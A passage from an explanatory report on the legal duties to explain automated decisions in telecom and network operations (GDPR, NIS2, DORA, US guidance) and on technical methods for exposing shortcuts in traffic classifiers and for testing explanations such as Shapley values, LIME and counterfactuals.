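The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the clearest right to an explanation, but only to people whose personal data an organisation uses. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), draft guidance by the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, explains the rules. When a decision made without human involvement has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 generally protects people from such decisions and, where it allows them, requires safeguards that include human intervention and a chance to contest the result. A recital also mentions an explanation of the decision reached. Recitals are not legally binding,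 but the ICO concluded that the articles imply a right to this explanation.

The Court of Justice largely settled the point on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. The customer asked the agency how it had reached that result. The Court held that Article 15 gives a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to the customer's data. The agency could provide this by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.

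The agency could not refuse simply by calling the information a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests. Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed a similar compromise, in which people can test what mattered to a decision without seeing the system's internals.

Phone operators often buy credit scores from agencies, so they also need to know who owes the explanation. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. An agency therefore cannot avoid the GDPR rules on automated decisions by arguing that the operator made the final choice. An operator that refuses customers automatically may also have duties. Customers will probably ask the operator first, so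 its contract with the agency should specify who will answer and how quickly.

The GDPR protects natural persons, not organisations such as hospitals. If the filter automatically cut off an accountant working from home, she might be able to demand an explanation under Article 15, provided losing her connection affected her seriously enough. A hospital cut off in the same way could not demand one on its own behalf, even if its emergency department needed the connection. Where a person makes the final decision, Articles 15 and 22 mostly do not apply, but the ICO still expects some explanation under the GDPR's general principles of fairness, transparency and accountability. The GDPR does not apply to a load forecast built from traffic totals that identify nobody.

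NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers telecom networks, cloud services and data centres. Under the national laws that implement it, operators must take proportionate measures against risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers, and senior managers must approve and oversee those measures. Management may therefore have to justify to an authority its decision to let a filter act alone, although NIS2 has no rule requiring anyone to explain a model's output. The directive covers loss of availability as well as intrusions, so a security tool that wrongly takes customers offline can cause a reportable incident.

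The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It affects telecom and cloud operators mostly through their contracts with these firms. When a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial firm and its supervisors rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must also help when an incident affects the service. If the filter blocked a bank's payments, the bank could use these rights to ask for test results and records. The hospital has no such rights under DORA, but it could negotiate similar terms.

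The hospital may also get some help from the EU's Open Internet Regulation, if its line is an ordinary internet connection. It limits when providers may block traffic, though it allows blocking that is necessary for network security. Providers must explain in their contracts how traffic management could affect the service, and they must have a procedure for complaints. The hospital could use these rules to challenge whether the block was necessary, which may be more useful to it than an explanation of the score.

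### Guidance in the United States

US federal guidance on AI in critical infrastructure recommends explanations but does not require private operators to provide them. The standards agency NIST published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework lists being "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and recommends that organisations explain, validate and document their models and interpret outputs in context. It distinguishes transparency (what happened in a system) from explainability (how the system reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user).

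In December 2025, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means systems that control physical equipment, so the guidance fits a data centre's cooling or fire protection better than its intrusion alerts. It treats poor explainability as a risk, since staff may struggle to diagnose errors in a model they cannot follow, and it calls for people to remain responsible for safety. It is also not binding on operators, although a contract or a sector regulator could make either document mandatory.

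US law does impose binding duties to explain, for instance in consumer credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons when a creditor turns them down. As in Europe, someone refused credit has a stronger claim to an explanation than someone cut off by a security system.

### Fitting the explanation to the recipient

Laws that require an explanation rarely specify its contents in detail. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute sort explanations into six types, which are useful well beyond data protection.

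- A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a particular decision in plain language.
- A responsibility explanation says who developed, manages and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- A data explanation covers what data went into the decision, and into training and testing the model.
- A fairness explanation describes the steps taken to avoid bias, and whether the system treated this person as it treats others.
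- A safety and performance explanation covers accuracy, reliability, security and robustness.
- An impact explanation describes how the organisation considered and monitored the system's effects on people.

The guidance was written for individuals affected by decisions about them, and it is not a statutory code even in the UK. But its explanation types help an operator match its answer to the person asking. In the hospital case, the engineer on shift needs the rationale and the data behind the block. The hospital needs those too, but it needs the responsibility explanation first, because at two in the morning knowing who can lift the block is more useful than any explanation of the score. The regulator mainly needs the safety and performance, impact, and responsibility explanations.

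The table applies the EU rules to one private telecom operator with four systems. The assumptions are that the operator is a designated critical entity, that it buys every system from an outside provider, and that any high-risk system enters service or changes significantly after 2 December 2027.

| System | Status under the AI Act | Who is owed what, and under which rule | Types that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
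| Fire-alarm controller in a data centre | High-risk under Annex III point 2 | The operator: usable instructions, output it can interpret and a system that keeps logs (Articles 12 and 13). Its overseers: the means to understand, override and stop the system (Articles 14 and 26). People harmed: no explanation under Article 86 | Safety and performance; responsibility |
| Load forecaster | Outside in the draft guidelines; arguable if a failure would endanger health and safety | Customers: no explanation of a forecast that uses no personal data. The cybersecurity authority: an account of how the operator manages the risks (NIS2) | Safety and performance; data |
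| Intrusion detector that blocks traffic | Outside in the draft if used solely for cybersecurity; arguable where a wrong block endangers health | A home customer seriously affected by an automatic block: the logic involved and a human review (GDPR Articles 15 and 22). A bank: audit rights and help with incidents, if the service supports a critical function (DORA, through the contract). A hospital: its contractual rights and a complaints procedure. The cybersecurity authority: a justification of the safeguards (NIS2) | Rationale and responsibility for customers; safety and performance, and impact, for the authority |
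| Customer credit check | High-risk under Annex III point 5(b) | The applicant: an explanation of an automated refusal and a chance to contest it (GDPR Articles 15 and 22, C-203/22); notice that AI is in use (Article 26); an explanation where a person decides on the basis of the AI's output (Article 86). The market surveillance authority: the results of the impact assessment (Article 27) | Rationale, data, fairness and responsibility for the applicant; impact for the authority |

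The GDPR rights in the table apply now, regardless of when the system entered service. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, because the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, although it did not explicitly postpone Article 86 itself.

In the table, someone refused a ten-euro phone contract is owed more explanation than a hospital whose emergency department has lost its connection. An operator can correct this in its contracts with customers such as hospitals. It could promise to name the blocked connection and the reason within minutes, and to provide a contact who can restore it at any hour. It could also promise to explain in writing within a week why the filter was allowed to block the connection, and to keep the records for as long as a claim is possible. A hospital negotiating such a contract should ask for a clause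 that provides compensation if the operator breaks these promises.

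## Choosing a model and checking what it has learned

An operator that promises to tell a hospital within minutes why something was blocked needs a filter whose decisions someone can explain. It can choose an interpretable model, which an engineer can read directly, or buy an opaque one and work out afterwards what it has learned. Working that out is difficult, because a model can score almost perfectly in tests while relying on accidental patterns in how the data was recorded.

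### The case for interpretable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models rather than build opaque ones and explain them afterwards. Her main reason, according to *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022), is that after-the-fact explanations are often unreliable and can mislead. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise it is wrong in some cases, and its reader usually cannot tell which. Rudin also disputes the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate.

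Her argument appeals to anyone who has to hold an operator to account. With an interpretable filter, the rules that the operator shows the regulator are the same rules that blocked the hospital, so the regulator can see whether they are bad.

Jacobs and colleagues consider this impractical for most network problems. They argue that the data are so complex that trained opaque models are increasingly used to find the patterns that matter. Whether this argument holds depends on how interpretable models work and what inputs engineers give them.

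A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A tree for the traffic filter might start with whether the customer has sent more than fifty gigabytes in the past hour. If so, the next question is whether the customer has used this destination before. If the destination is new, the filter blocks the transfer. The path through the tree explains the decision. But each level can double the number of paths, so a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 of them, and hardly anyone will read them all.

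A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. For example, a filter for data transfers might have three rules: allow any transfer to a registered medical service; otherwise, block transfers above twenty gigabytes to a new destination; otherwise, allow. The order matters because swapping the first two rules would make the filter block a hospital's first large transfer to a newly registered service. It also makes long lists hard to follow, since the fortieth rule applies only where the previous thirty-nine did not.

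An additive model gives each input its own points and adds them up. Suppose the filter blocks at six points, and the hospital's transfer gets three for its size, two for the hour and two for a new destination. The total is seven, so the filter blocks it. If the operator had already recorded the radiology service as a known destination, the total would have been five and the scans would have gone through. The points explain the decision accurately because the filter calculates it from them. However, the hour adds the same two points for every customer, although night-time traffic is suspicious from an office and normal from a hospital. The designer could subtract points for hospitals, but then the filter would also be less likely to block a theft from a hospital at noon. To avoid this, the designer has to add a separate term for the combination of customer and hour, and a model with many such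 terms is no longer easy to read.

All of these models work best when the inputs mean something to a person, as they do in some security datasets. CIC-IDS-2017, a public collection of simulated attacks, describes each flow (the packets exchanged over one connection) with 78 statistics, such as its duration and the average gap between packets. Other systems read raw traffic. One that Jacobs and colleagues examined treats each of the first 784 bytes of a session as a separate input. Another, nPrintML, splits the headers of a flow's first five packets into 4,480 inputs of one bit each. An engineer can easily follow a rule about byte 49, but cannot judge whether it is sensible without looking up what that byte holds, which can vary from one record to the next. Network data can also be so varied that an interpretable model becomes too large to follow. When Jacobs and colleagues trained a decision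 tree to imitate a classifier of thirteen kinds of attack, the tree had 899 nodes.

The objection is therefore strongest for raw traffic and much weaker where engineers can compute statistics they understand. In that case, an operator should have a good reason for choosing an opaque model, and the usual reason is accuracy.

### How much accuracy opaque models add

Some of the best recent evidence concerns models that identify which website or application produced a piece of encrypted traffic. Their designers borrowed a method from language models. They hide parts of a large amount of unlabelled traffic, train the model to fill in the gaps, and then train it further on labelled examples. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, tested six of these models, including one of their own. (They are a different team from the authors of the cloud survey.)

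In one task, the well-known model ET-BERT had to pick the right website out of 120 from a single packet. It was right 97.4% of the time when packets were split at random between training and testing, but 28.0% of the time when all packets from the same flow were kept on the same side of the split.

The random division had given ET-BERT a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer in the data but has no lasting connection with the task. Packets in the same connection have sequence numbers that are close together, which the receiver uses to put them in order. The model could match a test packet to a connection from its training data and repeat that connection's label. It could not do this in use, because each new connection starts from new random numbers. When Zhao and colleagues scrambled these numbers and the timestamps only in the test packets, ET-BERT's accuracy fell to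 19.5%. They also erased everything the model had learned from unlabelled traffic, then trained it on the labelled packets. It still scored 97.1% under the random division, so the first stage of training had contributed almost nothing to its high score.

Simpler models did better on the same task when the flows were kept apart. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, had macro-F1 scores between 78.0 and 82.4 out of 100, while the team's own model, Pcap-Encoder, scored at most 69.2. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases that it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over all classes, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The result is more convincing because researchers have little incentive to report that a simple method beat their own.

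However, the simpler models relied heavily on internet addresses and scored only 39.4 to 41.3 without them. Whether an address is a shortcut depends on the operator's goal. An address is good evidence of which website someone is visiting, but only until the website moves to another host.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, make a stronger case for opaque models. They split the data by flow, hid addresses and other identifiers, and mostly gave the models the first five packets of a flow instead of one. On the same website data, their new model, AlignTraffic, reached a macro-F1 of 89.20, against 58.50 for the simpler tree-based models. Its lead on three other tasks ranged from 5.97 to 24.01 points. On single packets from the website data, though, it scored 24.97 and the simpler models 63.73. These are the designers'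 own figures, from a preprint, so an operator should wait for someone else to reproduce them before choosing AlignTraffic over a simpler model.

When the team scrambled the contents of the first packet, AlignTraffic's accuracy on the website data fell from 90.35% to 61.14%, but scrambling the other four packets lowered it only to 89.04%. The first packet contains the unencrypted part of the server's reply. AlignTraffic therefore seems to recognise websites mainly by settings that anyone on the network can see, and it may do worse when websites change them. On traffic sent through Tor, which hides such details, its macro-F1 was only 25.78.

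Neither paper settles the argument with Rudin, because a random forest is also opaque. An engineer can follow one small tree but not the combined votes of many. Both papers show that the benefit of a complex model depends on the task, on what the testers hide and on what information the simpler model is given. Liu and colleagues gave their simpler models details of the server's visible reply, which may be why these models scored 63.73 on single packets without addresses, while those of Zhao and colleagues scored only about 40.

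Before buying an opaque model, an operator could have its own engineers fit a small decision tree or rule list to the same data, using the best statistics they can think of. The vendor should then show how far its product beats that baseline on flows, and preferably whole sites, that were absent from its training data. The operator should also ask how the product performs on rare classes, since hospitals may well be one of the less common kinds of customer in a traffic filter. On a private industrial dataset of 165 applications, AlignTraffic was 94.54% accurate, but its macro-F1 was 51.26, so it must have done badly on many of the less common applications.

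### Imitating an opaque model with a tree

Zhao and colleagues found ET-BERT's shortcut partly because they knew where to look. An engineer with no particular suspicion can train a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the opaque one, and inspect it for anything odd. Jacobs and colleagues built a tool called Trustee for this purpose. It produces a small decision tree in the following steps, using the team's suggested starting settings.

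1. **Query.** Trustee feeds the training records to the opaque model and stores the model's answers in place of the true labels. The tree has to imitate the model, including its mistakes.
2. **Train.** Trustee draws 30% of the records at random, sets some of them aside, and trains a tree on the rest.
3. **Correct.** It compares the tree's answers with the model's on the records it set aside. Where they differ, it adds those records to the pool again with the model's answers, so that later trees are more likely to get them right. It repeats the training and correction fifty times.
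4. **Select.** Out of the fifty trees, it keeps the one that agrees best with the model.
5. **Prune.** It ranks the branches of this tree by how many records each one classifies, and keeps the top ten.
6. **Check for stability.** It goes through the training, correction, selection and pruning ten times in all, which means training 500 trees. From the ten pruned trees that result, it picks the one that agrees most often with the others.
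7. **Report.** It produces a trust report that shows the tree, the share of records that follows each branch, and how the values of the important inputs are distributed. The report also covers what happens to the model's accuracy when someone removes the most important inputs and retrains it.

Trustee checks for stability because a single run can be misleading. When the team ran it fifty times on one model without this step, most of the resulting trees agreed closely with one another, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80%. Choosing the most typical tree guards against an outlier, but it does not help if all ten trees misrepresent the model in the same way.

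Trustee needs only some data and permission to query the model, so an operator can use it even if the vendor keeps the product's internals secret. The operator needs the vendor's cooperation to remove inputs and retrain the model, and to get the original training data, which the team recommends using. An operator should ask for both in the contract, or at least for the right to query the model.

A person still has to interpret the tree. If two or three inputs are enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's answers, the model may have found a shortcut, or the problem may be easy enough to solve without machine learning. Only someone who knows the network can tell which. Even a sensible-looking tree does not rule out shortcuts. Jacobs and colleagues point out that there is no known general method of proving that a model has none, although one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model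 is untrustworthy.

### Shortcuts in published models

The team applied Trustee to seven published models and found signs of problems in all of them, though they describe the problem as only likely or potential in three cases. They chose models whose code and data were public, and they warn that such a small selection does not represent the field. The cases are also old, with the newest dating from 2022 at the latest, but they are still useful because the team then tested what the trees suggested. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

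| Model | What it appeared to rely on | Score on the original kind of data | Score after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that detects VPN traffic | Bytes at the start of each record that reflect how someone captured it | 0.955 | 0.955 with three bytes altered; 0.398 with the first 128 altered |
| Random forest that detects Heartbleed attacks | Large server responses and connections left open | 1.000 | 0.000 on 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection |
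| nPrintML, which detects several attacks | A counter in each packet that differed between attackers and ordinary users | 0.999 | 0.990 after retraining on one header field alone; 0.282 on real campus traffic |

The first model was supposed to recognise traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt everything a user sends. Trustee reduced it to a decision tree with three questions about three bytes, and the tree reproduced the model's answers perfectly. Three bytes were enough because records of ordinary traffic began with a local-network header that about 90% of the VPN records lacked. The missing header shifted all the later bytes, so byte 49 held a protocol number in those VPN records but part of a device's hardware address in ordinary ones.

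The team then altered those three bytes in the VPN records to look like ordinary traffic. If the tree had captured how the model worked, the model would have misclassified every VPN record. Its score did not change, because it could use other bytes that carried the same information. Its performance fell to about the level of a coin toss only when the team altered the first 128 bytes. The tree correctly showed that the model relied on a recording accident, but it misidentified the bytes the model needed. An operator who reported the tree as the model's reasons would have given a false explanation, despite its perfect agreement score.

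Something similar happened with Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back parts of its memory. The tree indicated that the forest recognised the attack by the size of the server's largest response, which is a real symptom. When the team removed that input, the time between the server's packets distinguished the attacks from other traffic almost as well, because whoever generated the training data had left every connection open. The team then produced 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after stealing the data. The responses were about as large as before, so the tree would presumably have flagged them, but the forest missed every one. The tree's agreement with the forest on the training data had not carried over to a slightly different attack, which an attacker could easily produce.

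nPrintML's tree pointed to the time-to-live value, a counter that the sender's operating system sets and that each router along the way reduces by one. In the training data, attacks came from outside the network and ordinary traffic from inside, so the counter revealed the source of a packet without revealing anything about its intentions. Removing the counter did not help much, because with 4,480 inputs there were plenty of other accidents to exploit. On real traffic from a university campus, the model failed to recognise a single denial-of-service attack. The labels for that traffic came from another detector, Suricata, which makes mistakes of its own, but they are unlikely to account for such a large drop.

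A fourth case bears more directly on Rudin's claim about accuracy. Kitsune, a collection of neural networks, scores traffic by how unusual it is. Trustee's tree showed that Kitsune detected attacks by Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices, mainly from the number of packets. The simulated attack sent about six times as many packets per second as normal traffic. When the team spaced out the attack's packets, the scores fell to normal levels. Jacobs and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a boxplot, a textbook method for finding outliers, did about as well as Kitsune on the same attack. An operator could have achieved similar accuracy with a one-sentence rule, and anyone reading that rule would have seen how to evade it.

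### Collecting better data

When engineers delete an input that a model uses as a shortcut, the model can easily come to rely on another shortcut, as nPrintML shows. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on Trustee, tried changing the data instead in *In Search of netUnicorn*. Their platform, netUnicorn, lets researchers describe an experiment in a few lines of code and run it on many machines, which makes collecting new traffic easy enough to repeat.

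Researchers trained four models to detect brute-force attacks, in which a program tries one password after another. The training traffic came from a university campus, and the test traffic came from machines rented from three cloud companies. All four models had a perfect F1 score of 1.0 on the campus data, but only 0.56 to 0.66 on the cloud data.

Trustee's trees showed that the models were relying almost entirely on the time-to-live counter. The campus network had such a flat layout that nearly all ordinary traffic arrived with the same value, and the models treated any other value as a sign of an attack. That explained why most of the models' mistakes in the cloud were false alarms. The team collected new data from a more varied set of machines, but the scores rose only to between 0.61 and 0.78.

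The next trees exposed another shortcut, the amount of data the server advertised it could receive at the start of a connection. This amount could be weakly related to an attack, since a busy server accepts less, but it was not a sound basis for a detector. The team changed the attack program to open a new connection for each password, and added more, and more varied, ordinary traffic. After these changes, the models scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in the cloud. Their scores on the campus data fell to between 0.88 and 0.97, so a vendor who looked only at those scores would have thought the models had got worse.

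It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from removing the second shortcut, because the team changed the attack and the ordinary traffic at the same time. But collecting more data without looking at the trees worked much less well. When the team doubled the first dataset, collected the same way, the scores in the cloud stayed between 0.51 and 0.57. Doubling the second dataset gave 0.67 to 0.82. Deleting the suspicious input gave scores from 0.55 to 0.91, depending on the model and the dataset.

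The repaired models' average score still fell to 0.84 when the attacker switched to a different password-guessing program, and recovered to 0.93 only after the team trained them on both programs. The experimenters also generated all the traffic themselves, so even the best scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform on a live network. A vendor who has found a shortcut should be able to say what new data it collected and how the model then performed elsewhere, and the most useful lesson for an operator is probably to ask for this information.

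In the hospital case, engineers who saw that the tree relied on size and hour could have added overnight transfers from hospitals, broadcasters and companies that run backups to the training data. They would then have had to check the new tree, because it might have relied on something just as irrelevant.

### Measuring agreement on the alerts

A surrogate is only worth studying if it behaves like the model, and vendors can easily make the agreement look better than it is. Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 flows and raises 2,000 alerts, and the vendor reports that its surrogate agrees with the detector on 99.5% of flows. The 5,000 disagreements could include all 2,000 alerts. A surrogate that never raised an alert would score even higher, at 99.8%, because it would disagree with the detector on only those 2,000 flows.

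People who want an explanation are nearly always asking about an alert, so agreement has to be measured on the alerts themselves, in both directions. Suppose a better surrogate reproduces 1,500 of the detector's 2,000 alerts and adds 300 of its own. Overall agreement is now 99.92%, but the surrogate misses a quarter of the detector's alerts, and the detector never raised a sixth of the surrogate's alerts. If the hospital's block were among the 500 missed alerts, the operator would be explaining it with a tree that would have let the scans through.

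Trustee measures agreement with F1, which accounts for both kinds of error, but the result still depends on the averaging method. In this example, F1 is 0.79 for the alerts alone and 0.999 when averaged over both classes, weighted by the number of flows. An auditor should ask for the F1 for alerts alone and be suspicious of a vendor who can supply only the weighted average.

Pruning can make the problem worse. Trustee keeps the branches that classify the most records, so when alerts are rare, the branches that lead to them are among the first it removes. The team's test data for Heartbleed contained as few as three examples of the attack, against 680,000 of another class. Before extracting the tree, they had to balance the training data so that every class was equally common. An operator who wants to understand rare alerts should do the same, then check how well the tree agrees with the model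 on traffic in its normal proportions.

Even if the surrogate agreed with the model on every alert, that would not prove it had found the right reasons, as the VPN detector shows. Someone therefore has to change the inputs used in the tree and check whether the model's output changes too. These tests should include recent traffic and traffic from the customers whom a mistake would harm most. Those customers may account for so few alerts that an engineer can review each one by hand, for example if the filter has blocked hospital lines twelve times in a year.

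## Explaining a single decision and testing the explanation

A surrogate tree describes how a model behaves across thousands of records, but the engineer on shift usually has one alert in front of her. Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations can each tell her something about it. Their answers can differ even when nobody has made a mistake, because they answer different questions. An explanation can also misdescribe the model without anyone intending it to, so engineers have to test explanations before relying on them. (Suppliers who might want to mislead call for stricter checks.)

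### One alert and eight scores

Suppose the operator has changed its traffic filter so that it only raises alerts on hospital lines. At 2 a.m., a hospital sends 60 gigabytes to a destination it has never used. The filter scores the transfer at 0.95, above the alert threshold of 0.80. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the filter uses only three features: the outbound volume (A), whether the destination is new (B) and the hour (C).

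To find out what a feature contributed, the engineer has to see how the filter scores the transfer without it. She cannot leave the feature blank, because the model needs a value for every input, so she fills it in from a sample of other records called the background. Here the background is ordinary daytime transfers to familiar destinations. She keeps some features at the alert's values, takes the rest from a background record, and runs the filter on the combination. She repeats this for every background record and averages the scores.

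| Features kept at the alert's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Volume (A) | 0.35 |
| Destination (B) | 0.25 |
| Hour (C) | 0.05 |
| Volume and destination (AB) | 0.85 |
| Volume and hour (AC) | 0.35 |
| Destination and hour (BC) | 0.35 |
| All three (ABC) | 0.95 |

The volume alone adds 0.30 to the score and the new destination alone adds 0.20, but together they add 0.80. The hour affects the score only if the destination is new.

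Mixing records like this ignores any connection between the features. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes a different approach, which uses the expected score given the known features. If only hospitals send sixty gigabytes, the engineer would fill in the missing destination and hour from hospital traffic. The two approaches can give different answers for the same alert, so an explanation should include which one was used.

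### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players, and the payout is the 0.90 by which the alert's score exceeds the background average. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages these changes over every possible order.

| Order of revealing | Volume adds | Destination adds | Hour adds |
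|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, destination, hour | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Volume, hour, destination | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Destination, volume, hour | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Destination, hour, volume | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hour, volume, destination | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Hour, destination, volume | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

As a formula, the Shapley value of feature i is:

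φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the average score when the features in the set S keep the alert's values. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the volume, this gives ⅓ × 0.30 + ⅙ × 0.60 + ⅙ × 0.30 + ⅓ × 0.60 = 0.45.

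The three values add up to 0.90, so they account for the whole difference between the alert and the background. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used tool based on these values. The paper showed that only one way of dividing the score has a certain set of desirable properties, including adding up to the model's output. This is a good reason to use Shapley values if the engineer needs those properties.

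SHAP needs eight average scores for three features, and each additional feature doubles that number. A detector with 39 features would need about 550 billion, so SHAP usually has to take shortcuts. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the general version, KernelSHAP, assumes that features are independent and that the model is linear. Another version, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to speed up the calculation.

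### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a small surrogate model to the opaque model's behaviour around one record. It creates many variations of the record, runs the opaque model on each, and looks for a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the features, that reproduces the scores. Variations close to the original count for more. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises:

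Σ K(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here z is a variation, f(z) is the opaque model's score for it, and K(z) is its weight. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complicated formulas.

On traffic statistics, LIME usually makes its variations by adding random noise. For this alert, the eight combinations in the first table can stand in for them. Suppose that each feature that differs from the alert halves the weight. The best fit is then:

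score = −0.13 + 0.50 × volume + 0.47 × destination + 0.07 × hour

Each feature counts as 1 if it has the alert's value and 0 if its value comes from the background. The formula gives the alert 0.91 instead of 0.95, and gives an ordinary transfer −0.13, which is not a possible score. Unlike Shapley values, LIME's weights need not add up to the difference they are supposed to explain.

The engineer also has to decide how much less a combination counts as its distance from the alert grows, and her choice changes the result. If all eight combinations count equally, the feature weights are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05, which happen to match the Shapley values. If she uses only the alert and the three combinations that differ from it in one feature, the feature weights are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.10. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends checking how well the simple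 model imitates the original near the record. An operator that shows anyone a LIME chart should therefore also give the error of the fit.

### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation for this alert, the engineer looks for a version of the transfer, x′, that is as close as possible to the real one, x, but scores below the threshold:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.80

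The distance d should reflect how hard each change would be.

The table helps the engineer look for changes that would have prevented the alert. The score is still 0.85 with an ordinary hour in place of two in the morning, so changing the hour alone is not enough. A familiar destination brings the score down to 0.35, which is enough. Replacing the volume also brings it down to 0.35, but this is an average over many ordinary volumes, some of which might still trigger an alert, so the engineer has to try particular values. If she finds that the score stays below 0.80 for any transfer under forty gigabytes, she can tell the hospital that the filter would have raised no alert if the hospital had sent less than forty gigabytes or had used the destination before.

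Both statements are true, but the one about registration is more useful because the hospital can register the radiology service but cannot send fewer scans. A program that measures distance only in gigabytes and hours cannot account for this difference, so someone familiar with the customer has to choose which counterfactual to report. The Court of Justice accepted counterfactual explanations for credit scores.

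### Why the answers differ

The Shapley values rank the volume (0.45) above the destination (0.40). If the engineer instead removes one feature at a time from the complete alert, the two tie. Removing either lowers the score by 0.60, and removing the hour lowers it by 0.10. These falls add up to 1.30, more than the 0.90 being explained, because the part of the score that needs both a large volume and a new destination disappears whichever of the two she removes. Shapley values split that part between the two features, and the volume ranks higher because it raises the score more on its own.

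The destination matters most to the hospital because it is the only feature the hospital can act on. None of these rankings is wrong. An auditor who reads that volume was "the main reason" for an alert should ask which calculation produced the ranking and whether it fits the customer's question.

People also misread Shapley values as predictions of how a small change in the input would affect the score. The 0.45 measures how much the sixty-gigabyte transfer contributed to the score compared with ordinary volumes of perhaps two or three gigabytes. It gives little indication of whether a slightly larger transfer would have scored higher, or a slightly smaller one lower.

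*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this gap can be serious. Its theorem covers methods that are complete (the attributions add up to the difference from the background) and linear (a feature that acts independently of the others gets the same attribution as it would on its own). SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up how the output responds as the input moves in small steps from a reference record to the real one.

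Suppose an auditor wants to use the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with volume around sixty gigabytes. She can be right about models where it rises (call the worst-case probability her sensitivity) and about models where it falls (her specificity). Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any rule that relies only on the attribution:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does just as well, with 0.5 for each. The proof shows how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the alert and any chosen attribution, provided the family of models is moderately flexible, as neural networks are. This is possible because the designer can change the model far from the alert, where the background lies, without changing its behaviour nearby. Two filters can therefore respond to a larger transfer in opposite ways and still have the same attribution.

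This is a worst-case result and does not apply to simple linear models, but the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. Even in a very simple family of curves, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. In experiments on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than guessing for deciding whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the model was sensitive to it. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images.

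Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the exact question by running the model many times. To find out whether a slightly smaller transfer would score lower, the engineer can keep the destination and hour fixed and try twenty volumes between 54 and 66 gigabytes. This takes seconds and is more reliable than interpreting a chart.

### Five tests

Engineers can run the following tests on any of these explanations. A counterfactual has no ranking, so the deletion test for it consists of making the stated change and checking that the alert ends.

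| Test | What the engineer does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Replaces the highest-ranked features with background values, then does the same with low-ranked ones | The score barely moves for the highest-ranked features, or moves more for the low-ranked ones |
| Stability | Changes the inputs so slightly that the score stays almost the same, then explains the alert again | Different features lead, although the model still responds to deletion as before |
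| Repeatability | Explains the identical input again with new random numbers | Different features lead on each run |
| Agreement | Explains the alert by another method with the same background | The methods share few leading features, or disagree about whether a feature raised the score |
| Background | Explains the alert against another reasonable background | A different feature leads, and the explanation never said what it was comparing the alert with |

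### Deletion

The explanation of the example alert passes the deletion test. The correlation between its Shapley values (0.45, 0.40 and 0.05) and the falls measured in the test (0.60, 0.60 and 0.10) is 0.99, which is rare for real detectors.

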